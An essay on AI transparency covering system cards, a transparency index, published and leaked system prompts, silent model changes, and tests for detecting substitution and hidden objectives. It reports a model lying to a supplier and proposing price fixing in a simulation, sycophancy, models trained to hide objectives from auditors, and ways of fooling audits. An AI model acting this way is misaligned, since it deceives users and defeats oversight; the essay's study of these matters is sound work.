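A higher percentage in one company's card does not mean that its model is safer. In its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, which leaves about 466 violations per million. It extrapolated this from people's conversations with an earlier model, most of which presumably had nothing to do with harassment. Anthropic's 96.94% comes from requests it selected because they were harmful. OpenAI's estimate also excludes the rest of what it calls its safety stack, so it is useful for assessing the model alone, but ChatGPT users cannot learn from it how much the filters add or how many harmless requests they block.

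OpenAI mainly compares GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, with its own earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says Astra handles unsafe requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones. The second result matters because a developer can always make a model look safer by having it refuse more. But the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show what any particular intervention contributed.

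OpenAI also keeps a changelog for Astra's card, with entries dated six days after publication. Like most of Anthropic's entries, they concern the document, not the service. One helps readers judge the training, because it clarifies which alignment tests OpenAI built after training the model. A good score on those tests is better evidence, since the company cannot have trained the model on them. OpenAI also expanded its discussion of the tests' limits and warned that finding no failures does not prove the model is reliable in other settings.

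### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers more developers, but it assessed the models of 2025, and all of these companies have since moved on to newer ones. It scored 13 makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the resources that went into a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use. Seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, submitted reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, the team searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two team members scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

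IBM came first with 95 points out of 100, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14 each. Google scored 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26. Anthropic's total appears as 46 in one passage and 43 in another. Meta's score fell by 29 points in a year, a drop of about half.

The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 41, down from 58 in 2024, but this drop overstates the decline in openness. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the indicators, left only nine unchanged, and deliberately made several harder to satisfy. Only 30% of the companies they approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. These reports can reveal information that companies have never published before, so lower participation probably reduced the scores too. Some of the decline is real, however, as Wan and colleagues found companies that no longer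 disclosed facts they had once made public.

Three groups of indicators relate most directly to steering. The table shows how many each company satisfied, converted from the percentages that Wan and colleagues published.

| Company and model | Safeguards in the model (of 5) | Policy on model behaviour (of 4) | Safeguards in use (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
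| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the first group, companies scored points for naming the safeguards they added in post-training, connecting them to particular risks, reporting how well they worked, releasing the code and prompts for repeating those tests, and describing their protection against theft of the weights. No company released the code and prompts, so the best score was four out of five. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and IBM reported how well their safeguards worked. Google named its safeguards but neither measured them nor connected them to risks. Meta and Alibaba scored zero even though anyone can download their models, which supports the earlier point that releasing weights does not disclose what the developer did to them.

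The behaviour group covers what a model may and may not do, the style of response the developer wants, the default system prompt, and whether users can see the text a model generates while it reasons. Anthropic met all four indicators, so it must have disclosed a prompt. A score of three is ambiguous, because a company could get it by withholding its prompt or by hiding its model's reasoning.

Anthropic scored badly on training aims in 2025, which is consistent with the single sentence about them in its 2026 card. It earned at most three of the 34 points for resources, all for data acquisition, so it got none for describing the stages of training or their objectives. Six of the 13 companies, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, earned nothing for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Mitchell and colleagues had put basic facts about the model first on their form.

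A company can earn a point on the Index while disclosing little. Stanford CRFM's file on OpenAI includes a sample answer beside each indicator. The sample for naming post-training safeguards is two sentences stating that the company uses supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, and nothing else. A reader would learn almost nothing from such an answer about how the model handles a question on drugs or elections. The system prompt indicator requires the default prompt for only one of a company's channels. All 13 companies got the point for a changelog, which requires a record of new features, fixes and performance improvements for each version. A company can meet that standard without mentioning that it edited a prompt or retrained a filter between versions.

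The indicator on the effect of safeguards is more demanding. Its sample answer gives the success rate of attacks before and after post-training in five areas of risk. For misinformation, the rate falls from 0.80 to 0.02. Such figures would show where training had changed the model most. But the sample has no matching figures for harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would score perfectly. Anthropic's tables are better in this respect because they report the 0.49% rate of needless refusals alongside the gain in safety.

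The Index also doesn't cover whether users are notified while they are using a model. None of its 100 indicators covers whether a company routes some requests to a different model, or whether users find out when a filter has affected their answer. A developer that concealed every fallback could therefore get the same score as one that announced them all.

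## System prompts: what is published, what leaks and what is left out

Publishing a system prompt takes little effort because the text is already written in plain language. But only two major developers have made a practice of it for their chatbots: Anthropic since 2024, and xAI, which makes Grok, since 2025. Both leave things out, and xAI has not kept its published files up to date.

### Anthropic's archive

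Anthropic first released a system prompt in March 2024, as a one-off alongside Claude 3, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. It began publishing prompts regularly that August. VentureBeat reported that the company posted the prompts for three models and that its head of developer relations, Alex Albert, promised to log changes to the default prompts in its web and mobile apps. Anthropic still logs these changes, and each model now has its own page, some with several dated entries. The company also updates older entries. For example, its July 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 5 now mentions Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) date to November 9.

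A dated archive of system prompts lets outsiders see policy changes that a company has not announced. Neumann and colleagues used such an archive to show that, within a few months, Anthropic went from conditionally allowing creative writing with sexual or violent themes to ruling out graphic versions.

The archive is incomplete. Willison points out that Anthropic publishes no prompts for Claude Code, its programming agent, or Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Even for the chat apps, Anthropic publishes only one version of each current model's core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with web search turned on use other, unpublished versions. Anthropic did not mention other versions in an earlier wording of the page.

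### Grok and "white genocide"

On May 14, 2025, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" into its replies on X. The phrase refers to the false theory that white South Africans are being systematically exterminated. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the claims appeared for several hours and were unrelated to what users had asked. Grok told some users that its creators had instructed it to accept the theory as real.

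xAI explained itself the next night. According to its statement, quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*, someone had made "an unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 that Wednesday morning, Pacific time, to the prompt of the bot that answers on X. The edit had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which the company said broke its own policies. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that whoever made the edit had got around xAI's review process. The company had also blamed an unauthorised edit in February, after Grok briefly suppressed answers about Musk and Donald Trump spreading disinformation.

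xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review and to set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. It also said it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where, in the words of the statement carried by IT-Online, the public could "give feedback to every prompt change". It did not say who had made the edit or how. Grok supplied its own version of the instruction, which was to accept the theory and reflect it in answers "even if the query is unrelated". That fits what users saw. But Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* warns against trusting a chatbot on such a point, since all chatbots make things up.

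The published files soon proved incomplete. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison looked through the files and guessed that the cause was an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if Grok could support them. A few days later xAI blamed different text, including a statement that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison found that this statement appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and he urged the company to automate the process.

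The files did record some of the fixes. Neumann and colleagues found that xAI edited one Grok prompt several times within a week. xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims on July 9, added a similar one on July 12, and on July 15 told Grok to rely on its own analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

Late in 2025 the Future of Life Institute still credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text of its prompts. The company's files then covered Grok 3, Grok 4, two Grok features on X and the text that xAI inserts ahead of API requests, a kind of text Anthropic's archive has never included. But the releases appear to have stopped. In September 2026 the repository list of SpaceXAI, as the company is now called, showed that the Grok prompts were last updated on November 18, 2025, while three other repositories had been updated on September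 10, 2026. xAI's *Release Notes* record the launch of Grok 4.20 in March 2026, and outsiders cannot tell from the files whether the newer models receive the published prompts or different ones.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI does roughly the opposite of Anthropic. It does not publish ChatGPT's prompt, but it does publish the instructions for its coding agent. TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, describes more than 3,500 words of "base instructions" for GPT-5.5 in the open-source code of Codex CLI, the agent's command-line version.

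OpenAI also appears to use the hidden API messages that its Model Spec allows. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through the API, without supplying it, and got the right answer. When he added his own system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the date in French, so his prompt had not replaced the hidden one. Another user extracted what seemed to be the rest of the hidden prompt, which set the default level of detail to 3 out of 10. Willison thought the text was probably accurate but could not confirm it. A business that found GPT-5 terse would not have known whether the cause was the model, the business's own instructions or OpenAI's.

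In its sheets for late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no transparency about system prompts at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Several of these companies release model weights but don't disclose the prompts in their own chat services. In April 2026 Willison described Anthropic as the only major lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products, which was fair by then, given the state of xAI's files.

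| Developer | Prompt for its main chat product | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One version of the core prompt published | November 2026 |
| xAI | Published, but last updated in November 2025 | September 2026 |
| OpenAI | Not published | April 2026 |
| Google | Not published | April 2026 |
| Meta | Not published | April 2026 |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | Not published | Late 2025 |

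### What the prompts contain

Users regularly extract hidden prompts from chatbots and post them online. Ásgeir Thor Johnson, an Icelander who does this as a hobby, has built a large collection, which the Washington Post journalist Kevin Schaul used for an article in May 2026. *Understanding the secret commands behind AI* (2026), from the German research centre RC Trust, describes how the article let readers edit a prompt and see how the answers changed. According to in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»*, a Greek account of the article, the prompts Johnson collected range from 2,300 to 27,000 words per chatbot, and most of the rules deal with personality or with keeping answers in line with company policy.

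Many of the rules are about tone. OpenAI forbids ChatGPT to use stock phrases such as "If you want". Others protect the company, like Anthropic's order that Claude never reproduce song lyrics, even a single verse. The companies differ on sexual content, and xAI tells Grok that it has no restrictions on adult sexual material. xAI also tells Grok not to search for or rely on Musk's views when someone asks for its opinion on a contentious political topic. The company added that rule after users noticed in July 2025 that Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering questions about subjects such as Israel and Gaza.

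OpenAI's system prompt for Codex twice tells the model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless they are clearly relevant. Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'* (2026) summarises the company's explanation that it had accidentally rewarded metaphors about creatures while training a "Nerdy" personality for its models, and that the habit spread to unrelated answers. OpenAI has since retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. The instruction was a quick fix for a fault in fine-tuning, and for a time it was the main public sign of that fault.

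Drew Breunig, who writes about how companies build software on language models, finds similar patches in Claude's prompts. His *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026) compares extracted prompts for Fable 5 and its successor. In the newer prompt, Anthropic told Claude to stop saying "genuinely" and "honestly", and never to tell people that self-harm works or helps, even if they say so themselves. The second rule addresses a weakness that Anthropic had reported in Fable 5's system card.

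Deletions are harder to interpret. In the Fable 5 prompt, Anthropic told Claude not to foster reliance on itself, not to thank people merely for reaching out and not to encourage them to keep talking. It dropped these rules from the Fable 5.1 prompt. Breunig suggests two possible reasons: the rules may have made Claude end conversations too abruptly or reduced how much people used the product. A user would want to know which it was but can't tell from the prompt.

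Prompts have also grown. Breunig's *Claude's System Prompt* (2025) put an extracted Claude prompt at 16,739 words in May 2025, compared with 2,218 for one of OpenAI's models in ChatGPT. AI World's *System prompts and what they tell us about the chat* (2026), which sorted the paragraphs of extracted prompts by topic, reported that Claude Fable 5's prompt had reached about 25,000 words by July 2026. Only about 2,500 of those words concerned safety restrictions and users' wellbeing, so a long prompt is not necessarily a strict one. Instructions for tools and for memory, the feature that carries facts about a user from one chat to the next, account for much of the growth. The prompts for Grok and Alibaba's Qwen Plus were far shorter, partly because they contained few tools.

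### The WhatsApp help chatbot

In October 2026 WIRED reported on hidden instructions that Meta, which owns WhatsApp, had written for WhatsApp's support chatbot. Redact, a US company that makes tools for deleting content from the web, began scanning WhatsApp's help pages on October 8. According to TecnoAndroid's *WhatsApp, il chatbot di supporto aveva 102 istruzioni nascoste*, it examined 545 pages and found that 80 of them contained a total of 102 blocks of text that were invisible on screen but readable in the source code, so nobody had to extract them from the chatbot.

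In a block headed "What not to say", on the page about deleting an account, Meta told the chatbot not to recommend contacting any data protection authority, regulator or oversight body. Infobae's *Un fallo expuso instrucciones secretas del chatbot de WhatsApp* (2026) describes another block, for users who mention lawyers or legal action. Meta told the chatbot not to cite or interpret WhatsApp's terms of service and privacy policy for these users. It also told the chatbot not to mention privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, even if the user brought them up first.

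Suppose a woman in Italy has lost the phone number linked to her account and wants WhatsApp to delete her data. Under these instructions, the chatbot should tell her to wait until WhatsApp deletes the account after 120 days of inactivity. Yet WhatsApp recognises in its European privacy notice that she has the right to have her data erased and to complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission or her national authority. WhatsApp may have good reason not to delete an account by hand when it can't confirm who is asking, but that wouldn't justify keeping her from learning where she can complain.

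Redact's founder, Dan Saltman, said many of the instructions were simple and sent users to official support channels. Some of the instructions protected users, such as one that barred the chatbot from suggesting that a minor give a false age. The investigation recovered the rules but no record of conversations, so it is unclear how often the chatbot followed them or how many people missed information they needed.

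WhatsApp's spokesman, Joshua Breckman, blamed a technical error for the exposure and said the text was meant for the chatbot, not for users. He said the company wants its support chatbots to give the best advice about WhatsApp and not to offer legal advice, and that it informs users openly about their data rights. Avoiding legal advice is a reasonable defence of the ban on interpreting contracts, but a weaker defence of the ban on mentioning regulators, since a chatbot can tell someone where to complain without giving a legal opinion. Meta removed the text after WIRED's enquiry, and Breckman did not say how long it had been visible.

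### Checking a leaked or published prompt

The WhatsApp instructions are unusually well documented. According to РБК-Украина's *Скандальный слив кода*, journalists found the same text in copies of the pages archived on October 9, so the evidence remained available after Meta removed the original. When a chatbot recites its own prompt, readers usually have no outside record to check it against.

The chatbot may invent part of the text, paraphrase it, stop early or repeat something it found elsewhere. When a user seemed to have obtained the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version of Grok at the time, Willison noted that the model might have searched the web and found the prompt of the ordinary Grok 4. Even an exact copy shows only what one account received on one day with certain features turned on.

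Getting the same text repeatedly is better evidence that it is genuine than that it is complete. Willison obtained the same text several times for ChatGPT's study mode, a tutoring feature, and concluded that it was probably real. A model that was making up a prompt would probably vary it, but a model that always left out the same paragraph would also give consistent results. Tests of behaviour have similar limits. The question about the date showed that GPT-5 had received a hidden date, but it did not test the other lines in the extracted text.

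Published prompts provide another check on leaked ones. The extracted prompt for Fable 5.1 contains, word for word, the ban on "genuinely" and "honestly" that Anthropic published for the same model. This match makes the extraction more credible, but it doesn't directly verify the unpublished sections, which are the main reason to want a leaked copy.

Outsiders can also test whether a published prompt is in use. Anthropic's public text for Fable 5.1 includes a sample request for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and a sample answer in which Claude declines to draw Sonic, the video game character, and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, entered the same request and got almost the same reply, including the axolotl. That match is hard to explain unless the model had received the passage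 or trained on it, though the test can't show what else the model received.

For Claude, the unpublished part seems to be large. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), a French-language page that gives the prompt in English, contains a July 2026 text of about 3,000 words. If the full prompt for Opus 5 is about as long as the one extracted from Fable 5, the public can read roughly an eighth of it. Much of the rest is technical, but some of it affects users directly. For example, in the extracted memory instructions for Fable 5.1, Anthropic lists financial details that Claude should treat as sensitive, such as income and debts, and adds that Claude may store the amount of someone's rent or mortgage payment. In the search instructions, the company dropped its guidance on how many searches to run depending on a question's difficulty and told Claude to use as many as it needs to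 answer well.

An incomplete text can also mislead readers about what has changed. Anthropic's published prompt for Fable 5 told Claude it could end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning. The published prompt for Fable 5.1 omits this passage, so anyone comparing the two would conclude that Anthropic had withdrawn the feature. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the model described rules for ending conversations and attributed them to a block outside the published core.

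The rule on song lyrics raises the same problem. Anthropic added a long passage on lyrics, poems and extracts from books to the published prompt for Fable 5.1, with an exception for lyrics and poems first published before 1929. Willison doubted the timing was a coincidence, because news had broken a few days earlier that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic over lyrics. But the prompts Johnson had collected by May already included a ban on lyrics for Claude. If that extract is accurate, the lawsuit may explain why Anthropic expanded and published the rule, but the ban itself is at least several months older.

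## Undisclosed fine-tuning and unannounced changes to a live model

The code for Codex included OpenAI's instruction not to mention goblins, which anyone could read, but it didn't show the training fault that led to the instruction. A developer can disclose a prompt by copying it out, but fine-tuning leaves only altered weights, which people can't read.

### What a record of fine-tuning would contain

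A full record would include the training examples, the guidelines for the people who write and rate answers, and the reward signals, or scores, used in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the things the company rewards: answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that follow its Model Spec, and that users like. The weight given to each signal also shapes the model's final behaviour.

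Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the company scores two possible answers from 0 to 1 for accuracy and user approval. A frank answer gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 80% of the total and approval for 20%, the frank answer scores higher, 0.80 to 0.58. If the company changes the weights to 40% and 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.60, and training will make flattery more likely. The examples and the raters' guidelines are the same in both cases, and no document contains an instruction to flatter users.

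A model can learn a behaviour from training data that only describes it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted odd behaviours in models to see whether auditors could find them. They trained some of the models on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations of an AI called PRISM-4. The documents described the planted behaviour without demonstrating it, and the models adopted it when told that they were PRISM-4.

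The effects also spread beyond the subject of the training. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) fine-tuned a small Llama model on computer code and found that it also continued Wikipedia articles differently. So even a reader with the complete record would have to test the model to learn how it now handles other subjects.

### Behaviour specifications and how well models follow them

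*Make The Prompt Public*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the effects of advanced AI, says it is impractical for companies to release the whole training process or for outsiders to sort through it. The group asks companies to publish the behaviour specification instead, as OpenAI does with its Model Spec and Anthropic with Claude's constitution. If a rule covered only prompts, a company that wanted to manipulate opinion could still do so through fine-tuning. The group relies on whistleblowers and the ordinary penalties for corporate lying to stop a company from publishing one specification and training on another.

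A specification records what the developer wants, so readers can't learn about unintended faults from it. The developer may also update it only after changing the model. On October 3, 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company retrained GPT-5 Instant to respond better to emotional distress. On October 27, it extended the Model Spec's guidance to delusions and mania, and described some of these additions as longstanding goals made more explicit.

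OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the October model complied with the company's guides to desired behaviour in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, compared with 27% for the August version. OpenAI chose these cases because models tend to fail them, so neither figure describes ordinary use. Clinicians who judged whether responses were desirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, which suggests that some answers could follow the company's guides and still seem wrong to a competent clinician.

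Anthropic ran a broader test for the system card of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It picked 40 areas where following the constitution means acting differently from a generic well-behaved model. For each area, Claude Opus 4.7 conducted about 25 conversations designed to force a choice between the two behaviors. Opus 4.7 then graded the roughly 1,000 transcripts on 15 dimensions, including honesty and avoidance of harm, from −3 for a clear violation to +3 for complete alignment. Mythos 5 came first or tied for first among five Claude models on every dimension.

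An Anthropic model produced this ranking of Anthropic's other models, and Anthropic warns that the grader may favour models that reason as it does. The averages can also hide rare violations. A model that scores +2 in 95% of conversations and −3 in the rest averages 1.75, which looks much like steady good behaviour.

Fable 5 behaved worse in another test in the same card. The testing company Andon Labs had it run a simulated vending-machine business and told it that the less profitable competitors would be shut down. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier it had a cheaper quote. It also proposed fixing prices with its rivals, after calling this unethical and illegal in its reasoning. It knew it was in a simulation and used this as an excuse, and it refused to commit insurance fraud. Still, someone who had read only the constitution would not have expected the lie or the proposal to fix prices.

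### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement) when the company updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version praised users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

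By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, OpenAI edited the system prompt as a quick fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is the same shift in weights as in the business-plan example, but nobody at the company intended it.

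The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Their approval was a poor check for sycophancy, because user approval had helped cause the problem. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and launched anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI disclosed all this in stages. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called the statement "relatively thin". The fuller account of May 2 named the new reward signal but did not give its weight or any measure of how much more sycophantic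 the model had become.

OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates from then on and to explain their known limitations. It has since listed many small updates. In June 2025 it disclosed that it was withdrawing a week-old version of its o4-mini model because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. But the entry for a change to GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 is a single sentence about teaser-style phrasing and lists no limitations. In February 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally cut GPT-5.2's reasoning time for 25 days, starting on January 10, for users who had chosen the "Extended" setting.

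### The rerouting of sensitive conversations

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT's router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen.

On September 27, users reported that technical data accompanying ChatGPT's replies named a model they had not selected, "gpt-5-chat-safety". *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, published the next day by a pseudonymous user (Lex, 2025), examined 48 exchanges. GPT-5 answered a plain request to shorten the last reply, but the safety model answered a similar request that began by calling the reply amazing and addressed the chatbot by a pet name. Lex was openly hostile to the router, and one pair of messages can't establish what triggered the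 router, but neither message showed any distress.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded the same day, saying that OpenAI was testing the system on "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder noted that this description was broader than the one in the earlier post. Paying subscribers complained that they were not getting the model they had chosen, and Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they could not turn the routing off.

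Turley also said that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. This is weak notice, since users would think to ask only if they already suspected a switch. Because the router handled each message separately, the question could also go to a different model from the one that wrote the puzzling reply.

Many of the switches were probably unnecessary, because real crises are a tiny share of traffic. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 500 in a million, contain signs of suicidal thoughts. If a detector caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of all other messages, it would reroute 450 messages per million correctly and 9,995 by mistake, so about 96% of the switches would be errors. The company might reasonably accept that if the safer model's answers were nearly as good for everyone else. Users can't judge this, because OpenAI has reported the effects of retraining its default model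 but no error rate for the router.

OpenAI confirmed the rerouting again on October 27, the day it published its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), more than three weeks after the model update the addendum covered. OpenAI has since developed "safety summaries", which let warning signs in one conversation affect how ChatGPT handles a later one. These will make experiments like Lex's harder to interpret, since ChatGPT may treat the same message differently depending on the user's earlier chats.

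### Testing whether two models are the same

Lex relied on a model name that OpenAI had left visible. Without such a clue, outsiders have to compare answers. A single different answer means little, because a model picks its words partly at random, so Gao and colleagues turned the comparison into a statistical test:

1. Choose a set of prompts. They used 25 unfinished passages from Wikipedia in five languages.
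2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from the service and ten from a reference, such as the published weights or the same service at an earlier date.
3. For each prompt, count the positions at which two answers have the same character. Then calculate D = (average match within the reference answers) + (average match within the service's answers) − 2 × (average match between the two groups).
4. Mix all the answers, deal them at random into two new groups and calculate D again. Repeat this many times. If the real D is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the sources differ.

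Suppose the reference gives "cat" and "car", and the service gives "dog" and "dot". Each pair matches in two positions. Of the four comparisons between the groups, only "cat" and "dot" match, in one position, for an average of 0.25. So D = 2 + 2 − 0.5 = 3.5. The other two ways of dividing the four words into pairs give −1 and −2.5, so the real grouping has the highest D. But with only three possible groupings, that would happen by chance a third of the time. With 250 answers on each side, there are enough groupings for the test to rule out chance.

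In simulations, the test caught a typical compressed or watermarked model about three times in four (a median power of 77.4%). It caught fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 served models that differed from the weights Meta had released. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers that passed.

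A failed test does not prove dishonesty, because compression or a software error can also cause a failure. With a closed model, the test can only compare new answers with saved ones. Anyone who had saved enough of GPT-4o's answers could probably have shown in April 2025 that the model had changed, but not that it had become sycophantic.

### Newer tests and their error rates

Few people save answers in advance, and repeated testing used to be expensive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cut the cost by a factor of about 30 by using prompts on which two next tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest randomness setting, an unchanged model sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other, while even a slight change to the weights tends to break the tie. If the tie is even, an unchanged model has a 1 in 4 chance of giving the same token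 three times in a row. The chance of it doing so on all of five such prompts is about 1 in 1,000, so fifteen short answers can reveal a change. The team monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A public changelog directly confirmed only one of these, where the provider had redirected requests to a different model.

A provider might replace the model for only some requests. *DiFR* (2025) describes a successor to Gao's test that compares each answer from the service with about 100 from a local copy of the model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, found that when the auditor allowed for legitimate differences in settings, neither this method nor Gao's had any power to detect a provider replacing the model for 10% of requests. Its own method adjusts for differences that affect the whole batch, then counts the individual answers that the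 claimed model would still be very unlikely to write. This worked well against most substitutes. With ordinary user settings, however, it never detected a substitution when the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform, answered 10% of requests. A quiet update usually produces a closely related version of the model, which is the hardest kind of substitute to detect.

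In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) found that long conversations cause false alarms because models imitate the style of earlier turns. When the reference answers came from new chats, a standard version of Gao's test wrongly rejected all nine models Tian tried, in 55% to 100% of trials. Tian instead sends the same conversation to the official service several times and checks whether the suspect answer stands out from the replies. This can expose a reseller that switches models partway through a conversation, but not a developer that changes the official service itself.

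*KBF* (2026) uses factual questions at the edge of what a model knows, where different models make different mistakes. It raised no false alarms in 44 trials, though the true rate could be as high as 7%.

| Test | Reference needed | False alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Weights or saved answers | 5% by design | 77.4% median for compressed or watermarked models |
| Chauvin and colleagues | Saved answers | Depends on the threshold | Scores a changed model above an unchanged one 90% of the time |
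| *KBF* | Answers from the genuine model | 0 of 44 | 155 of 155 model swaps |
| *API-TAIL* | Weights | At most 6.9% | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with 10% of requests replaced |
| Tian | Official service | 5.6% | 81% of sessions after four turns |

The detection rates can't be compared directly, because each team looked for different changes. They also apply only if the provider treats auditors like other customers. Tian trained a simple classifier that recognised 98% of several common kinds of test question while mistaking 1% of real requests for tests. A dishonest provider could use such a classifier to give only auditors the genuine model, although questions like KBF's were much harder to recognise.

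### Searching for a hidden objective

To learn what training has done, auditors have to investigate the model's behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the systems that grade answers, even by exploiting their errors, and to hide this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which had only API access, did not. With only one model and four teams, differences in skill could partly explain the result. But Sheshadri and colleagues cite another exercise of this kind in which auditors without internal access could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

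Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so they could repeat the exercise many times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses. When it could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which gave the model many pieces of raw text to continue without the usual markers of who is speaking, raised this to 58.0%. Makers of closed chatbots rarely allow that kind of access, so outside auditors would probably need their cooperation to use the tool.

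Access to the model's activations helped less than the human exercise might suggest, raising success somewhat on the easier models but lowering it on those trained most strongly not to confess. The investigator often followed false leads, and unlike the successful human teams, it never saw the training data. On the hardest group of models, success averaged 22.2% across all tools. These planted behaviours may be easier to find than faults that emerge from ordinary training.

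Even a diligent auditor can miss behaviour that a model shows only in some situations. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this by chatting, because the investigator had no reason to claim to work there. When it could make the models write the user's side of the conversation, it succeeded in 29 of 32 runs on two of them, because they invented users who said they were from Anthropic.

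A statistical test might detect the side effects of such training on unrelated text, but only by comparing the model with a version from before the training. If a closed model has had the behaviour since its release, outsiders have no earlier version to compare it with. They are also unlikely to catch a safeguard that silently alters a tiny share of requests.

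## Safeguards the user cannot see: the Claude Fable 5 case

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a safeguard that users could not see, and dropped the safeguard within about two days. The company intended silent degradation, which means deliberately making some answers worse than the model could give and presenting them as its normal work. A user who gets a refusal knows she has no answer and can look elsewhere. With an announced fallback, she gets a weaker model's best effort and is told so. With silent degradation, she gets an answer that looks normal, and she may spend days building on it.

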